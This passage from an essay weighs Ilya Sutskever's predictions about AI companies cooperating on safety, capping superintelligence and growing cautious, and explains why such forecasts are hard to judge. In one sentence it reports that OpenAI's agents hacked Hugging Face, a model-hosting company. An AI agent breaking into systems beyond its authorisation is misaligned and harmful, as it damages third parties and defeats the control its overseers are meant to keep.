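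### Cooperation and caution

Sutskever's clearest prediction was that fiercely competing AI companies would work together on safety as AI grew more powerful. He said he had first predicted this about three years earlier. By the time of the interview, OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken what he called a small first step, so he was partly predicting that existing cooperation would grow.

The steps taken in 2026 were larger. In early December, after recent advances in cryptography, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement on encryption. Mowshowitz reports that they and the US government urged a rapid move to methods designed to resist quantum computers. This cooperation on security doesn't require any of the companies to slow its own research.

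*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, and to put safeguards in place before each further step. A year earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence "was somehow capped", though he did not know how to do this.

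Sutskever also thought the companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI felt powerful to the people who build it. Proposing a limit for everyone commits a company to little until the others agree, so steps it takes alone are better evidence for this prediction. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development lists steps Anthropic has already taken by itself. Anthropic also let METR work inside the company for about three months.

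Other events point the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November, while their leaders were calling for restraint. After Wiblin recorded his July review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An accident like that may make a company more careful, but it also means that its earlier precautions were not good enough.

Sutskever also expected companies to settle on a common goal for their systems, such as caring about all sentient life. This prediction remains undecided, because the joint statement and the proposed limits cover security and speed but not which values an AI should have.

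### Why the verdicts are uncertain

None of the critics attached probabilities to these statements, so nobody can say how surprised they should be by what happened. Suppose that by "5 to 20 years" Sutskever meant a 10% chance that the learner would arrive in the first five years, spread evenly, or 2% for the first year. He would then have given a 98% chance to a first year without the learner, which is what happened. Someone who gave even odds would have given that outcome 50%, so the evidence favours Sutskever by about 2 to 1. Against someone who gave the learner a 10% chance of arriving that year, it favours him by only 1.09 to 1.

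Sutskever's range will be wrong if somebody builds the learner before November 2030 or if nobody has built it by November 2045. People might disagree about whether it has been built. Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, but a model that companies had trained for every job in advance would not be the eager and ignorant learner Sutskever described.

Stating a probability makes a prediction about a single event only slightly easier to judge. Erdil told Patel that AI had about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029. If it happens, that alone won't show whether he was mistaken or unlucky. Sutskever's historical periods are even less precise. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* gives the start of the new age of research as 2026, plus or minus a few years.

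The predictions are also hard to judge because the methods changed. The critics said that more RL would not be enough by itself, and nobody tested that. Part of GPT-6's ARC-AGI-3 score came from software that preserved its hidden reasoning. Companies added mid-training before RL, and OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on one problem. Success with this mixture doesn't show whether RL alone would have been enough.

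Each change can therefore support either side, because optimists can call it an ordinary improvement to the existing recipe and critics can call it one of the new ideas that the recipe needed. Karpathy, for example, expected three to five more major changes to the training algorithms, but the leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot count how many they have already made.
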